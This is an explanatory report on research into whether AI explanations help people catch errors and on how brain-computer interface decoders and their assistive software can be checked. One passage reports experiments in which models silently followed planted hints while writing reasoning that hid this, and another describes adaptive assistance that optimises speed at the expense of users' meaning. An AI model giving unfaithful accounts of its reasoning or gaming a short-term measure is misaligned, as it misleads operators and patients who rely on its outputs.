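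The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could already spot those mistakes unaided, and they received feedback after every review, so they may have learned to discount the AI after seeing it fail on easy cases. Explanations may therefore be most persuasive when people are least able to judge the answer themselves.

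For some groups, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, but these groups were not significantly more accurate than those shown automatic highlights. On the beer reviews, however, 70% of people rated the AI's help useful when it came with hand-picked highlights, against 57% when it came with confidence alone.

Professionals with relevant knowledge might do better than online workers. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 US hospital clinicians on descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. An AI model rated the likelihood of each condition, and about half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray areas on which it based its ratings.

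The researchers trained some of the models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant such errors to be obvious, because the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the illness.

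Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps could have restored more than half of the lost accuracy. A full recovery is very unlikely, even though the models' errors were supposed to be obvious enough to allow one.

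To catch a mistake using a heat map, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the rating is unreliable, and then make the diagnosis without it. Anyone who takes the map as a sign that the software has examined the X-ray won't get past the first step. The clinicians also completed an online survey, with no patient in front of them, and each saw only three cases with a biased model, so they had little chance to learn the pattern in its errors.

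Later research on heat maps found a similar result. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

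### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right, and don't accept bad advice simply out of gullibility. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, accepting the answer can seem sensible.

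To test this, the researchers ran five studies with 731 people. In each study, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, normally right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path did not measurably reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but in 50-by-50 mazes it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Following a line and looking for a wall is much less work than solving a maze of that size. When the researchers wrote out the same path in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. The words contained the information needed to find the mistake, but tracing them through the maze was slow.

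In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers on average. The group was very small, and software that can detect a crossed wall could withhold the answer instead. Still, the result shows that people will reject advice when the mistake is plain enough, which the clinicians' results might lead readers to doubt.

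In a study with 114 people, paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance. Drone operators and clinicians have far more at stake, but they also have less time, and unlike a maze, the situations they face can change while they decide.

Fok and Weld generalize the result, arguing that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is slow to find but quick to check. Whether an explanation makes an answer easy to check depends more on the task than on the explanation's format. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify Einstein's birthplace, but a highlighted sentence from a film review isn't enough to verify that the review is favourable, because the next paragraph may say the opposite.

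They support the rule with 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a similar benefit that researchers could credit to the explanation. In three of them, the team did better than either member alone, but it also did so without explanations.

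Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were available, which weakens the match as evidence for their rule. Doing better than both the person and the AI is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could help an operator catch several more mistakes and still leave the team less accurate than a very good AI working alone. The maze study is stronger evidence for the rule, since Vasconcelos and colleagues changed how much effort checking took and then measured what people did.

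A check may also show that a suggestion is wrong without showing what is right. If a suggested route goes through a wall, that route is wrong, but there may still be another way out. An operator can easily check "Number 14 is not on the cleared list" against the list. A close-up thermal image makes a tank easier to recognise but may still leave the operator unsure, and a battery forecast can't be fully checked until the flight is over. In cases like the last two, an explanation can only make a mistake more or less likely to be noticed.

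When nobody can verify an answer in time, accepting it may be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person accepts one of the AI's rare wrong answers, calling that overreliance judges the decision with hindsight. They prefer to ask whether the person followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right. For safety, researchers need to measure both this and how often people accept wrong answers. An operator who reasonably accepts a system's answer can still fly a drone into a power line, and the remedy may then be to improve the sensor rather than to make the operator more suspicious.

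### What recent reviews add

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have not overturned these findings. In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) found that people classified things more accurately with support from an AI that explained its outputs, but the explanations were not the main cause of the improvement. The type of explanation seemed to make little difference, while the size of the effect varied with a study's risk of bias.

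A later meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 4,589 participants and compares people who had AI support with explanations to people who had no help. That comparison can help an organisation decide whether to buy such a system, but it cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, reviewers would need to pool results only from cases where the system was wrong.

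Fok and Weld's rule also fits poorly with Haag's finding that the type of explanation hardly matters. Both may be right, because reviewers usually sort explanations by format, such as heat maps or examples. If people's ability to check an explanation also depends on the task, each format will include a few explanations they can check and many they can't, and the averages for each format will look similar.

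### Ways to make people check

Designers have tried to reduce overreliance by changing what people must do before accepting an answer. Each method has a drawback that is easy to overlook in a laboratory where people have one task and no deadline.

**Asking for a judgement first** should stop people from starting with the system's answer. Fok and Weld note that explanations can anchor people's thinking when they see them too early. But all of Nguyen's participants gave a first judgement, and the chatbot users still abandoned most of their correct ones. Recording an answer does not give people a reason to defend it. The method is also slow. If each of four drones makes one proposal a minute and a first judgement takes ten seconds, the operator spends 40 seconds of every minute on these judgements.

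**Forcing a pause** has worked better when the system is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues that tested several ways of making people think harder, such as a delay before the AI's explanation appeared. These reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that surveys its operators could remove the feature that was helping them catch errors. If a system makes four proposals a minute, a five-second delay on each would take up a third of the operator's time, unless the operator could use the delay to look at the image.

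**Showing evidence against the answer** gives people who doubt it something to check. Some of Bansal's participants saw highlights supporting both the AI's answer and the alternative. In a pilot study, this seemed to reduce overreliance by drawing attention to passages readers might have skipped, such as a negative ending. In the main study, these two-sided explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone, and fewer people found them useful.

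Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. In each set of 50 reviews, half fell below this threshold, including seven of the AI's eight mistakes. The AI made the eighth with high confidence, so people saw only the argument for its answer. When the AI's confidence was below the threshold, people agreed with it less often, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. On the logic questions, people who rejected the AI's answer still had to find the right one among the others.

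Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar rule for drone security. When the software's confidence is low, the operator would have to match its claim to a specific trend in the data before confirming a countermeasure. They have not tested the rule, and it depends on good calibration, meaning that the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In their experiment, confidence did not predict correctness, so the rule would have slowed people on correct alerts about as often as on wrong ones.

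*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted. When both explanations were wrong, they reinforced each other. A picture and a sentence generated from the same faulty label are therefore a poor substitute for a second sensor, even if they look like two pieces of evidence.

A system could instead present evidence for and against several options without recommending any of them. Fok and Weld suggest that this may keep people active in the decision, but that it takes more time and effort. This approach suits a clinician with half an hour better than a pilot with ten seconds. Explanations that make checking quick have the advantage here because they reduce the extra work that any of these methods requires.

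People may also need to see the outcomes of their decisions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for experiments that test how people learn while working with AI. The feedback on Bansal's book reviews may have led to such learning. In a flood search, feedback would also have to cover the roofs that went unchecked because the operator refused a detour, and checking them would take extra flight time.

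### Reasons written by language models

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, it writes the explanation as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. Its training rewards text that people find convincing or helpful, so the explanation can be fluent without describing the calculations that produced the answer.

In Nguyen's chatbot, one model classified the alert, other programs estimated which features had mattered, and the language model only summarised their results. A mistake in either of the last two stages could produce a false reason for a correct verdict. To check the estimates, the researchers replaced the values of up to five top-ranked features with other realistic ones and measured how far the classifier's probability for its original verdict fell. A large fall suggests that those features mattered. This test does not check whether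 the chatbot described the estimates accurately.

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can be more informative than a reason produced afterwards, because the model uses it as input while working towards the answer, but it is still incomplete. In experiments from 2025, researchers planted hints in questions and found that models often changed their answers to follow a hint without mentioning it in the visible reasoning. An operator who read that reasoning would have seen an orderly argument that left out the hint's effect on the answer.

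Readers do not reliably make up for this. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. A long chatbot explanation also takes a lot of effort to check, like the written directions through the maze.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether people can verify an explanation matters more than whether it describes the system's real reasoning. If a chatbot writes that number 14 is on the list of cleared buildings, the operator can check the list and reject the detour if the claim is false, whatever information the software used. The real reasoning matters more in training and debriefing, because a false account there could mislead the operator on every later flight.

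## Why is the output of a neural decoder hard to explain?

A neural decoder's output is hard to explain partly because its evidence is a few seconds of voltages from the scalp, and nobody can recognise "grasp" in them, not even the person whose brain produced them. By contrast, when a chatbot's explanation mentions a cleared building, a drone operator can check the list of cleared buildings. The relation between the brain signal and the intention also changes from day to day. When other software completes the user's words or guides a robotic arm, a good result may depend very little on the brain signal.

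### From brain signal to four probabilities

Suppose a person controls a robotic arm with four commands (grasp, release, move and rotate) and gives each one by imagining a different movement. The decoder works on a short window of recorded brain activity. With 22 electrodes, each sampled 250 times a second, a two-second window holds 11,000 numbers.

Software filters out slow drifts and electrical hum, then reduces the window to features. When someone imagines moving a hand, brain rhythms of roughly 8 to 30 cycles a second usually weaken over the area that controls it, so many decoders measure the power in that band at each electrode. Neural networks learn their own filters from labelled examples. In both cases the decoder produces a score, s, for each command. A neural network usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

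p_i = exp(s_i) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3) + exp(s_4)]

If the scores are 2.0 for grasp, 1.2 for move, 0.5 for rotate and 0.1 for release, the probabilities are 55%, 25%, 12% and 8%. The arm then grasps, or waits if its designers require a higher probability.

Unless the designers include a "no command" option, the four probabilities add up to 100% even when the user is clenching their jaw or watching television. "55% grasp" therefore means only that grasp fits the window better than the other three commands do. The window might not closely resemble any training example.

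An engineer could write out every multiplication that led to the decoder's output of 55%, but this would not help the user. People can't feel their own brain rhythms, so the user has no observation to compare with the decoder's evidence.

### Another day, another person

Kim and Parker Jones report that their decoders were less accurate on data further from the training data. A neural network called EEGNet was right 72% of the time on its training data, 58% on validation data and 46% on the final test. A second decoder, which compares patterns of correlation between electrodes, scored 59% on the validation data but 30% on the test, barely better than guessing, so choosing between the two by validation score would have meant picking the one that did worse on the test.

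Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, attribute such instability to changes in attention and fatigue, to electrodes that shift or make poorer contact, and to muscle and eye movements. They had two people read sentences and silently recall them, repeating the same sentences over several days. They then measured how similar pairs of recordings were, with higher figures meaning greater similarity:

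| Pair of recordings | Same sentence | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, close in time | 21.7 | 21.5 |
| Same person, different days | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Different people | 14.3 | 14.8 |

Recording on another day lowered the similarity between recordings by more than three points, while changing the sentence lowered it by less than one. The part of the signal that a decoder needs is therefore small compared with the part that changes for other reasons. The size of the day-to-day drift is less certain, because on a second measure, recordings from different days were about as similar as recordings made close together. The researchers also chose their two participants from seven volunteers based on their scores on an attention test, so less attentive users might produce signals that vary more.

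The usual remedy is to recalibrate the decoder. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* reports that the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) team whose copilot helped a paralysed man move blocks retrained his network on two later days. Recalibration can restore accuracy, but it makes earlier explanations out of date. If a user learns on Monday that the decoder tends to confuse "move" with "rotate", it may have a different weakness on Thursday. Users change too, because they learn to produce clearer signals with practice.

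### When 90% confidence means 50% accuracy

A display could show the decoder's confidence beside each command. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far that confidence is from the decoder's actual accuracy. Researchers sort the outputs into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs:

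ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n is the total number of outputs, n_m is the number in bin m, acc_m is the share of those that were right, and conf_m is their average stated confidence. Suppose a decoder issues 100 commands:

| Average confidence | Commands | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 0.05 |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.40 |

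The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.20, so the stated confidence differs from the actual accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. Kim and Parker Jones measured ECEs of 0.22 to 0.41 in their four decoders.

This decoder is about equally accurate at every level of confidence, so displaying its confidence does more harm than good. A user who sees "90% grasp" has good reason to let the arm continue, but the command is wrong half the time. A cautious user who accepted only the commands marked 90% would reject 70 commands, 33 of them correct, and half of the commands they accepted would still be wrong.

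Engineers can often reduce the ECE by rescaling the probabilities. In this example, they could make the display read 48% every time, which matches the overall accuracy and brings the ECE to zero if all the outputs go into one bin. The user would then know that the decoder is poor, but not which commands to doubt. So besides a low ECE, the decoder needs accuracy that rises with confidence. Researchers can show whether it does by reporting the accuracy in each bin.

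Checking this for one user would take several hundred commands, and the signal may drift in the meantime.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI* (2025), which compares confidence estimates from traditional decoders and neural networks, reports that researchers have given the problem little attention in decoders of imagined movement. It also notes that neural networks tend to be overconfident. An interface that switches to a more accurate network could therefore display less trustworthy confidence estimates.

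### What a map of electrodes can explain

Researchers can examine what a decoder responds to in several ways. A saliency map shows how much the score for "grasp" would change if the signal at each electrode and moment changed slightly. Relevance methods divide the final score among the inputs by working backwards through the network's layers. Other methods show which rhythms became stronger or weaker, or estimate where in the brain the signal began. Estimating the signal's origin requires extra assumptions, because different patterns of brain activity can produce the same voltages on the scalp.

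| Method | What it shows | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency and relevance maps | Which electrodes and moments influenced the output | Developers looking for faults |
| Band-power features | Which rhythms rose or fell, and where | Researchers comparing the decoder with known physiology, and some users in training |
| Source location | Which brain areas probably produced the signal | Neuroscientists and clinicians |

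Suppose a map shows that the "grasp" score depends mostly on electrodes near the temples. A researcher would suspect that the decoder has learned to detect jaw clenching, because the muscles there produce much larger voltages than the brain does. It is valuable to discover this before a patient uses the arm. But the user mainly needs to know whether the decoder identified the movement they imagined, and the map doesn't show that. Even if the map is centred on the hand area, the decoder may output "grasp" when the user imagined "release".

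Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena (2023) argue in *Explainable artificial intelligence approaches for brain-computer interfaces* that a map of the brain can show which regions influenced a prediction, but someone still has to judge whether the model was right to use them. They also cite a warning by Haufe and colleagues that even the weights of a simple linear decoder can mislead. For example, if electrode A picks up a signal about the hand mixed with noise, and electrode B picks up only that noise, a good decoder subtracts B from A. Electrode B then has a large weight although it carries no information about the hand.

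An experiment can sometimes identify the source of a signal more convincingly than a map. The UCLA researchers needed to know whether their decoder was reading attempted leg movements or the eye movements that accompany them. During training, they displayed prompts such as "Left Leg" at any of eight positions on the screen, so the direction of the user's gaze did not predict the correct movement. When they tried to predict the prompt's position from the network's internal features, they did no better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the decoder was not relying on eye movements, though it does not rule out signals from other muscles.

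### Who the explanations are for

Rajpura and colleagues reviewed 84 studies of explanations for brain-computer interfaces, published from 2015 to early 2023. Most tried to justify a model's results to researchers or help developers improve it. They placed only two under "usability and control". The imbalance is large, though the reviewers sorted the studies by their own judgement, and their search for the words "explainable" and "interpretable" may have missed work that gave users similar information under another name.

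One proposed design space is built around four questions: what the interface is for, why someone needs an explanation, who that person is, and how to provide it. For a robotic arm controlled by a neural decoder, the answers depend on who needs the explanation. A developer improving the decoder may need a map averaged over thousands of windows of neural data. A user controlling the arm needs to know why it has just moved and what to do about it. A regulator may want evidence about how the decoder fails across many people.

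The most helpful explanation for the user may have nothing to do with the model. Rajpura and colleagues argue that users and their families deserve to know why an interface is not working, including when a sensor has failed or come loose. If the explanation is that the electrode above the user's left ear is loose, a carer can easily check this and fix it. The design space does not settle which explanations help people catch wrong commands, and the reviewers call for objective ways to evaluate explanations.

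Newer proposals aim more directly at users, but researchers have barely tested them with people. *OmniNeuro* (Aghaei Nia, 2026) describes a system that turns features of the EEG into sound while a person imagines moving. Pitch represents the system's confidence, and loudness represents "mental effort", which the system estimates by comparing signal strength on the two sides of the head. If the probability of a movement is between 40% and 60%, the sound fades and the screen shows a message that the signal is unclear. A language model writes a report afterwards.

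On existing recordings from 109 people, OmniNeuro was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a standard decoder. Those people never heard OmniNeuro's sounds or read its reports. Aghaei Nia also reports that explanatory feedback made signals 14% less variable in a simulation. Only three people tried the feedback, for half an hour each, and then gave interviews.

One of them had often failed with such interfaces. The system reported muscle activity and suggested relaxing the jaw, which seemed to help. A user can test this kind of explanation at once. Another participant felt hopeful on seeing an arrow drift slightly even when no command followed. With a decoder this inaccurate, the drift could easily have been noise, so the display may have encouraged the participant without giving any information. Aghaei Nia presents the interviews as a source of ideas for larger trials.

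Mahrouk (2025), in *Symbolic Feedback for Transparent Fault Anticipation in Neuroergonomic Brain-Machine Interfaces*, proposes a system that uses symbols to describe changes in the user's state and warns of coming errors. It predicted errors up to about 2.3 seconds ahead, which would be long enough to stop a slow arm. All the users were computer simulations, so the reported gains in understanding and trust provide no evidence about how people would react.

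### Who moved the cursor?

A decoder's output is harder to explain when other software, such as the AI copilot in the UCLA study, helps produce the result. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, study co-author Sangjoon Lee says the copilot's sources include the decoder's current output, the history of the user's control, the nature of the task and information about the surroundings, such as a video feed of the arm.

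Besides moving blocks with the arm, participants in the study had 24 seconds per attempt to steer a cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. The copilot for this task was a neural network that had learned by trial and error to help the cursor reach its target. With the copilot, the participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate, and the healthy participants at 2.1 times theirs, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

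Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* applied this result too broadly when it reported an almost fourfold gain in tasks such as moving a cursor or operating a robotic arm. The ratio can't describe the participant's results with the arm, because he had no successes without the copilot in the shorter block task. The three healthy participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 trials without the copilot and 63 of 80 with it, so the copilot also helped people who could already do the task.

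The number of hits doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the participant's brain signals. An attempt in this task failed only when time ran out, so a cursor that moved through the eight positions, pausing at each, could have scored hits with no information from the brain. That is an extreme case, but it shows why researchers need to know what a copilot can achieve when its decoder input is random. The bioengineer Eduardo Fernández told Science Media Centre Spain that the approach reduces mental effort without taking control away from the user, which may well be true but can't be measured by counting hits alone.

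*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) distinguishes several properties that a system can lack even when its task score is good. Intent fidelity is whether the result matches what the user meant, authorship is whether the words are still the user's own, and agency is the user's sense of being in control. A system can preserve one without another. If a user means "I'm cold" and the system produces "Could someone please bring me a blanket?", the message may get the right result in words the user would never choose. If a decoder-controlled arm moves smoothly to the wrong cup, the user may have felt in control until the last second.

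Nagarajan is especially concerned about assistance that adapts. A system might learn that users accept long, polite sentences quickly and start to offer more of them, even as the sentences match what the users mean less closely. Nagarajan calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting", where changes in the assistance improve a short-term measure, such as speed, but make a longer-term goal worse. The article is a perspective with no experiment, so it does not show how often this happens.

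It does suggest a useful test, in which researchers would keep the decoded brain evidence the same and vary the assistance. They could compare the decoder alone, with automatic completion, and with completion that accounts for uncertainty. Differences in the results would then come from the assistance.

Replaying recorded signals works best for speech. Users controlling a moving arm change their brain signals in response to what they see, so a replay would miss part of the effect. Belsare and colleagues found that people apparently steered a joystick-controlled arm differently when they could see the software's prediction. In a live experiment, researchers could vary the assistance at random and ask users afterwards what they had meant, but a fluent sentence from the decoder might persuade some users that it was what they had meant.

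### Words that the language model supplied

Decoders of speech often combine brain evidence with a language model's estimate of which word is likely to come next. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. It adds two scores for each candidate:

total score = neural score + λ × language-model score

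A larger λ gives the language model more influence. Suppose a patient wants to say "Please close the drawer". The neural evidence gives "drawer" 60% and "door" 40%, while the language model gives "drawer" 10% and "door" 90%. If both scores are logarithms of these probabilities and λ is 1, "door" wins with a combined probability of 86%. If λ is 0.1, "drawer" wins with 55%. In the first case, the neural evidence favored the right word but the language model changed the result, and the nurse can't tell from the output because "Please close the door" is also an ordinary sentence.

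Researchers choose λ to make the output as accurate as possible, which gives the language model more influence when the brain signal is poor. In the MEG study, the best λ fell as the researchers combined more recordings of each word. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) found that decoding imagined speech relied more on the language model than decoding heard speech did. That study tested 13 trained musicians on two poems, so the exact balance may differ for conversation.

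The second paper suggests that future interfaces rely more on language context when the neural evidence is uncertain. This should produce more correct words on average, because people often say predictable things. But the errors will tend to occur in unusual messages, such as "Don't call my son", which a language model may change into something more common. Patients with unusual requests therefore have the most to lose from this assistance, and a listener has little reason to suspect a mistake because the output sounds ordinary.

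### Replacing the brain signal with noise

The opposite test keeps the language model and removes the brain data. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this with models meant to turn EEG into sentences. They trained and tested each model on real EEG from ZuCo, a dataset of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, then trained and tested it again on random numbers.

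The researchers scored the output with BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of generated words that also appear in the correct sentence. They tested the models both with and without teacher forcing, which means supplying the correct previous words at every step, as earlier studies had done. Without it, each model had to build on its own previous words.

| Language model and test | Real EEG | Random numbers |
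|---|---|---|
| BART, own previous words | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| BART, correct previous words | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| T5, own previous words | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| T5, correct previous words | 43.5 | 43.6 |

Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words as it predicts each new one, raised the scores far more than real EEG did. A patient can't use it, because nobody knows the correct words in advance. Without it, the models wrote fluent sentences unrelated to the text. For a lukewarm film review, the model trained on EEG wrote about a man's election to the US House of Representatives, and the model trained on noise wrote about a man with a degree in political science.

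Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with eight models and again found no statistically detectable difference between EEG and noise on ZuCo. They argue that EEG contains some information about language, but that it is hard to detect in ZuCo because sentences are rarely repeated. On their own dataset of repeated sentences, they compared numerical representations of the EEG with those of the text. The correlation was about 0.17 for the best model and 0.07 with noise.

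This result needs a better control. All eight models have the same noise scores, to two decimal places, on the new Chinese dataset as on the English one, which suggests that the researchers reused the old scores. The new test also used sentences that had appeared in training. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that the test does not show that a decoder can generate a new sentence.

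A score well above chance can be just as misleading. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic and Grant-Richards (2026) tested a decoder for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain. The decoder ranked the correct answer first among 100 candidates 43% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The score hardly changed when the researchers replaced all the brain data with zeros, because nearly all of it came from the language model.

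Other decoders do depend on the brain. Yang and colleagues describe an fMRI decoder that combined a language model with scores based on brain activity. When researchers replaced those scores with random ones, decoding fell to chance. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) reports a more positive result for EEG. Its decoder extracts keywords, and a language model reconstructs a sentence from them. Keywords from real EEG worked better than random ones, but the reconstruction also drew on a collection of sentences made for the task, so it had more help than it would in open conversation.

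The choice of score also affects which decoder looks best. In one comparison that Yang and colleagues report, an early EEG decoder ranked first of three systems on the usual measure, word overlap, with a BLEU-1 score of 11.9. But on a test of meaning, which matches a decoder's output to the right sentence among 24, it scored 4.2%, the same as guessing. A newer system called SemKey scored 16.2% on that test, despite a lower BLEU-1 score of 9.0.

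Random numbers are also an easy control to beat, because they lack the structure of real recordings. The MEG study on timing shortcuts therefore added a stricter control, which keeps the decoder's representations of real brain activity but assigns them to the wrong words. If the correct pairing gives much better results than the shuffled one, the decoder must be using something specific to each word.

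Passing this test shows only that brain signals help on average. In a sentence of ten words, the brain signal might have determined three and the language model the other seven, and the patient's carer can't tell which are which. An interface could compare the output with and without the brain signal and mark the words that changed. The marks would show where the signal had made a difference, but the patient would still have to confirm that the words were right.

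## How can a decoder's output become an instruction that a person can check?

Software can turn a decoder's output into a checkable instruction by restating it as a goal with a named action, object and place, and showing that goal before anything moves. A person or a program can then compare it with the intended goal. For example, a person who wants a cup on a shelf can easily answer no to "Put the bowl on the shelf?", but can't confirm or deny "55% grasp".

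### From brain signal to "put the cup on the shelf"

Suppose a person with paralysis uses a robotic arm in a kitchen and wants it to move a cup from the counter to a shelf. The translation could have eight steps:

1. **Probabilities.** The decoder gives "put away" 70%, "hand over" 20% and "pour" 10%.
2. **Named goal.** Software selects "put away", the most probable action.
3. **Object and place.** A camera finds the objects and surfaces in view. The user selects the cup and the shelf, either by looking at them or through further brain signals.
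4. **Ordered plan.** A planning program lists the movements: go to the counter, grasp the cup, go to the shelf, release the cup. A checking program then tests the list.
5. **Restatement.** The screen shows "Put the cup on the shelf?"
6. **Approval.** The user answers yes or no.
7. **Execution.** The arm carries out the approved plan.
8. **Record.** The system stores the probabilities, the plan, the question, the answer and the result.

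The object and place have to come from a separate step because many decoders output only a verb. GUARDIAN, the checking software from Kim and Parker Jones, works with decoders whose four outputs are grasp, release, move and rotate, so something else has to supply the cup and the shelf. Each extra choice adds a chance of error. If the action, object and place are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole instruction is right only 51% of the time.

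Decoding each movement separately would be worse. Moving the cup takes four commands, and the best decoder in the GUARDIAN study was right 46% of the time. At that rate, all four commands would be right in fewer than 5% of attempts.

The table follows two mistakes through the steps. In one, the system decodes "bowl" when the user meant "cup". In the other, it decodes everything correctly, but the planning program puts the movements in the wrong order.

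| Step | Decoding error | Planning error |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, object and place | Put the bowl on the shelf | Put the cup on the shelf |
| Ordered plan | Go to counter, grasp bowl, go to shelf, release bowl | Go to counter, go to shelf, grasp cup, release cup |
| Program's check | Passes | Fails, because the arm has left the counter before it grasps the cup |
| Restatement | "Put the bowl on the shelf?" | Not shown |
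| User's answer | No | Not needed |

The decoding error passes the program's check because moving the bowl is feasible. The user catches it on reading the wrong word in the restatement. The user would probably have missed the planning error at that step, because "Put the cup on the shelf?" is what they want. The program should therefore check the plan before the user sees the question.

Software should also write the question from the plan the arm will carry out. If it used the decoded goal instead, and the planning program had replaced the cup with the bowl, the screen would show a question about the cup while the arm prepared to move the bowl.

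A plan predicts that the cup will end up on the shelf if every movement succeeds. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis on robots that follow spoken or written requests, distinguishes such predictions from observations of what the robot actually changed. The system's record should keep the two separate as well. If the cup slips and the system records "cup on shelf" anyway, the next plan will start from a false description of the kitchen.

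### What a program can check and what only the user can

A program can check any condition if it has a description of the condition and the necessary data. It can compare the cup's position with the arm's reach, look for collisions along the path, and confirm that the hand is empty before a grasp. It can also catch some decoding errors. If the decoder outputs "grasp" while the hand already holds the cup, the user almost certainly meant something else.

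The planning program can check a plan only against its description of the kitchen. If that description doesn't record whether a cup is full, the program would accept a plan that tilts a full cup of tea on the way to the shelf. The user or a carer might see the steam and reject the plan. Only the user can confirm the goal, because no measurement of the arm or the kitchen can show whether they wanted the cup moved.

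Some users can answer a confirmation question only through the same decoder that may have misread their goal. Asking can still help, because a yes or no is usually easier to decode than a choice among many goals. Suppose the system decodes the goal correctly 80% of the time and the answer correctly 90% of the time. In 100 attempts, the arm would carry out 72 right goals and 2 wrong ones, so about 3% of its actions would be wrong, compared with 20% without the question. However, the system would also reject 8 right goals by misreading a yes as a no, and every question takes time.

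If the system read only 70% of the answers correctly, about 10% of the arm's actions would be wrong. Both figures assume that errors in reading the goal and the answer are independent. A loose electrode could easily cause both errors, which is a good reason to take the answer through a blink, a sound or a switch if the user can manage one.

### How GUARDIAN decides when to halt

GUARDIAN adds automatic checks between the decoder and the arm. It begins by making the decoder's probabilities less extreme, to allow for overconfidence. It mixes each one with 25%, the probability that each of four commands would have if the decoder had no information:

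mixed probability = α × decoder's probability + (1 − α) × 0.25

For the decoder called EEGNet, α is 0.8. If the decoder gives grasp 55%, move 25%, rotate 12% and release 8%, the mixed probabilities are 49%, 25%, 15% and 11%. The order of the commands stays the same, so mixing cannot correct a wrong command and can only make a halt more likely.

GUARDIAN then makes three checks on the signal:

- **Entropy** measures how widely the probabilities spread over the commands. It is the sum of −p × ln(p) for the four mixed probabilities, divided by ln(4), so that 0 means certainty and 1 means four equal probabilities. The arm halts at 0.75 or above.
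- **Artefacts** are unwanted signals, such as those from muscles. The software measures the strength of the signal between 20 and 45 cycles a second at each electrode, compares it with the user's normal level and averages the results. The arm halts if the average is at least 2.5 standard deviations above normal.
- **Oscillation** is rapid switching between commands. The arm halts if the most probable command changes at least three times within ten consecutive readings, which cover a tenth of a second.

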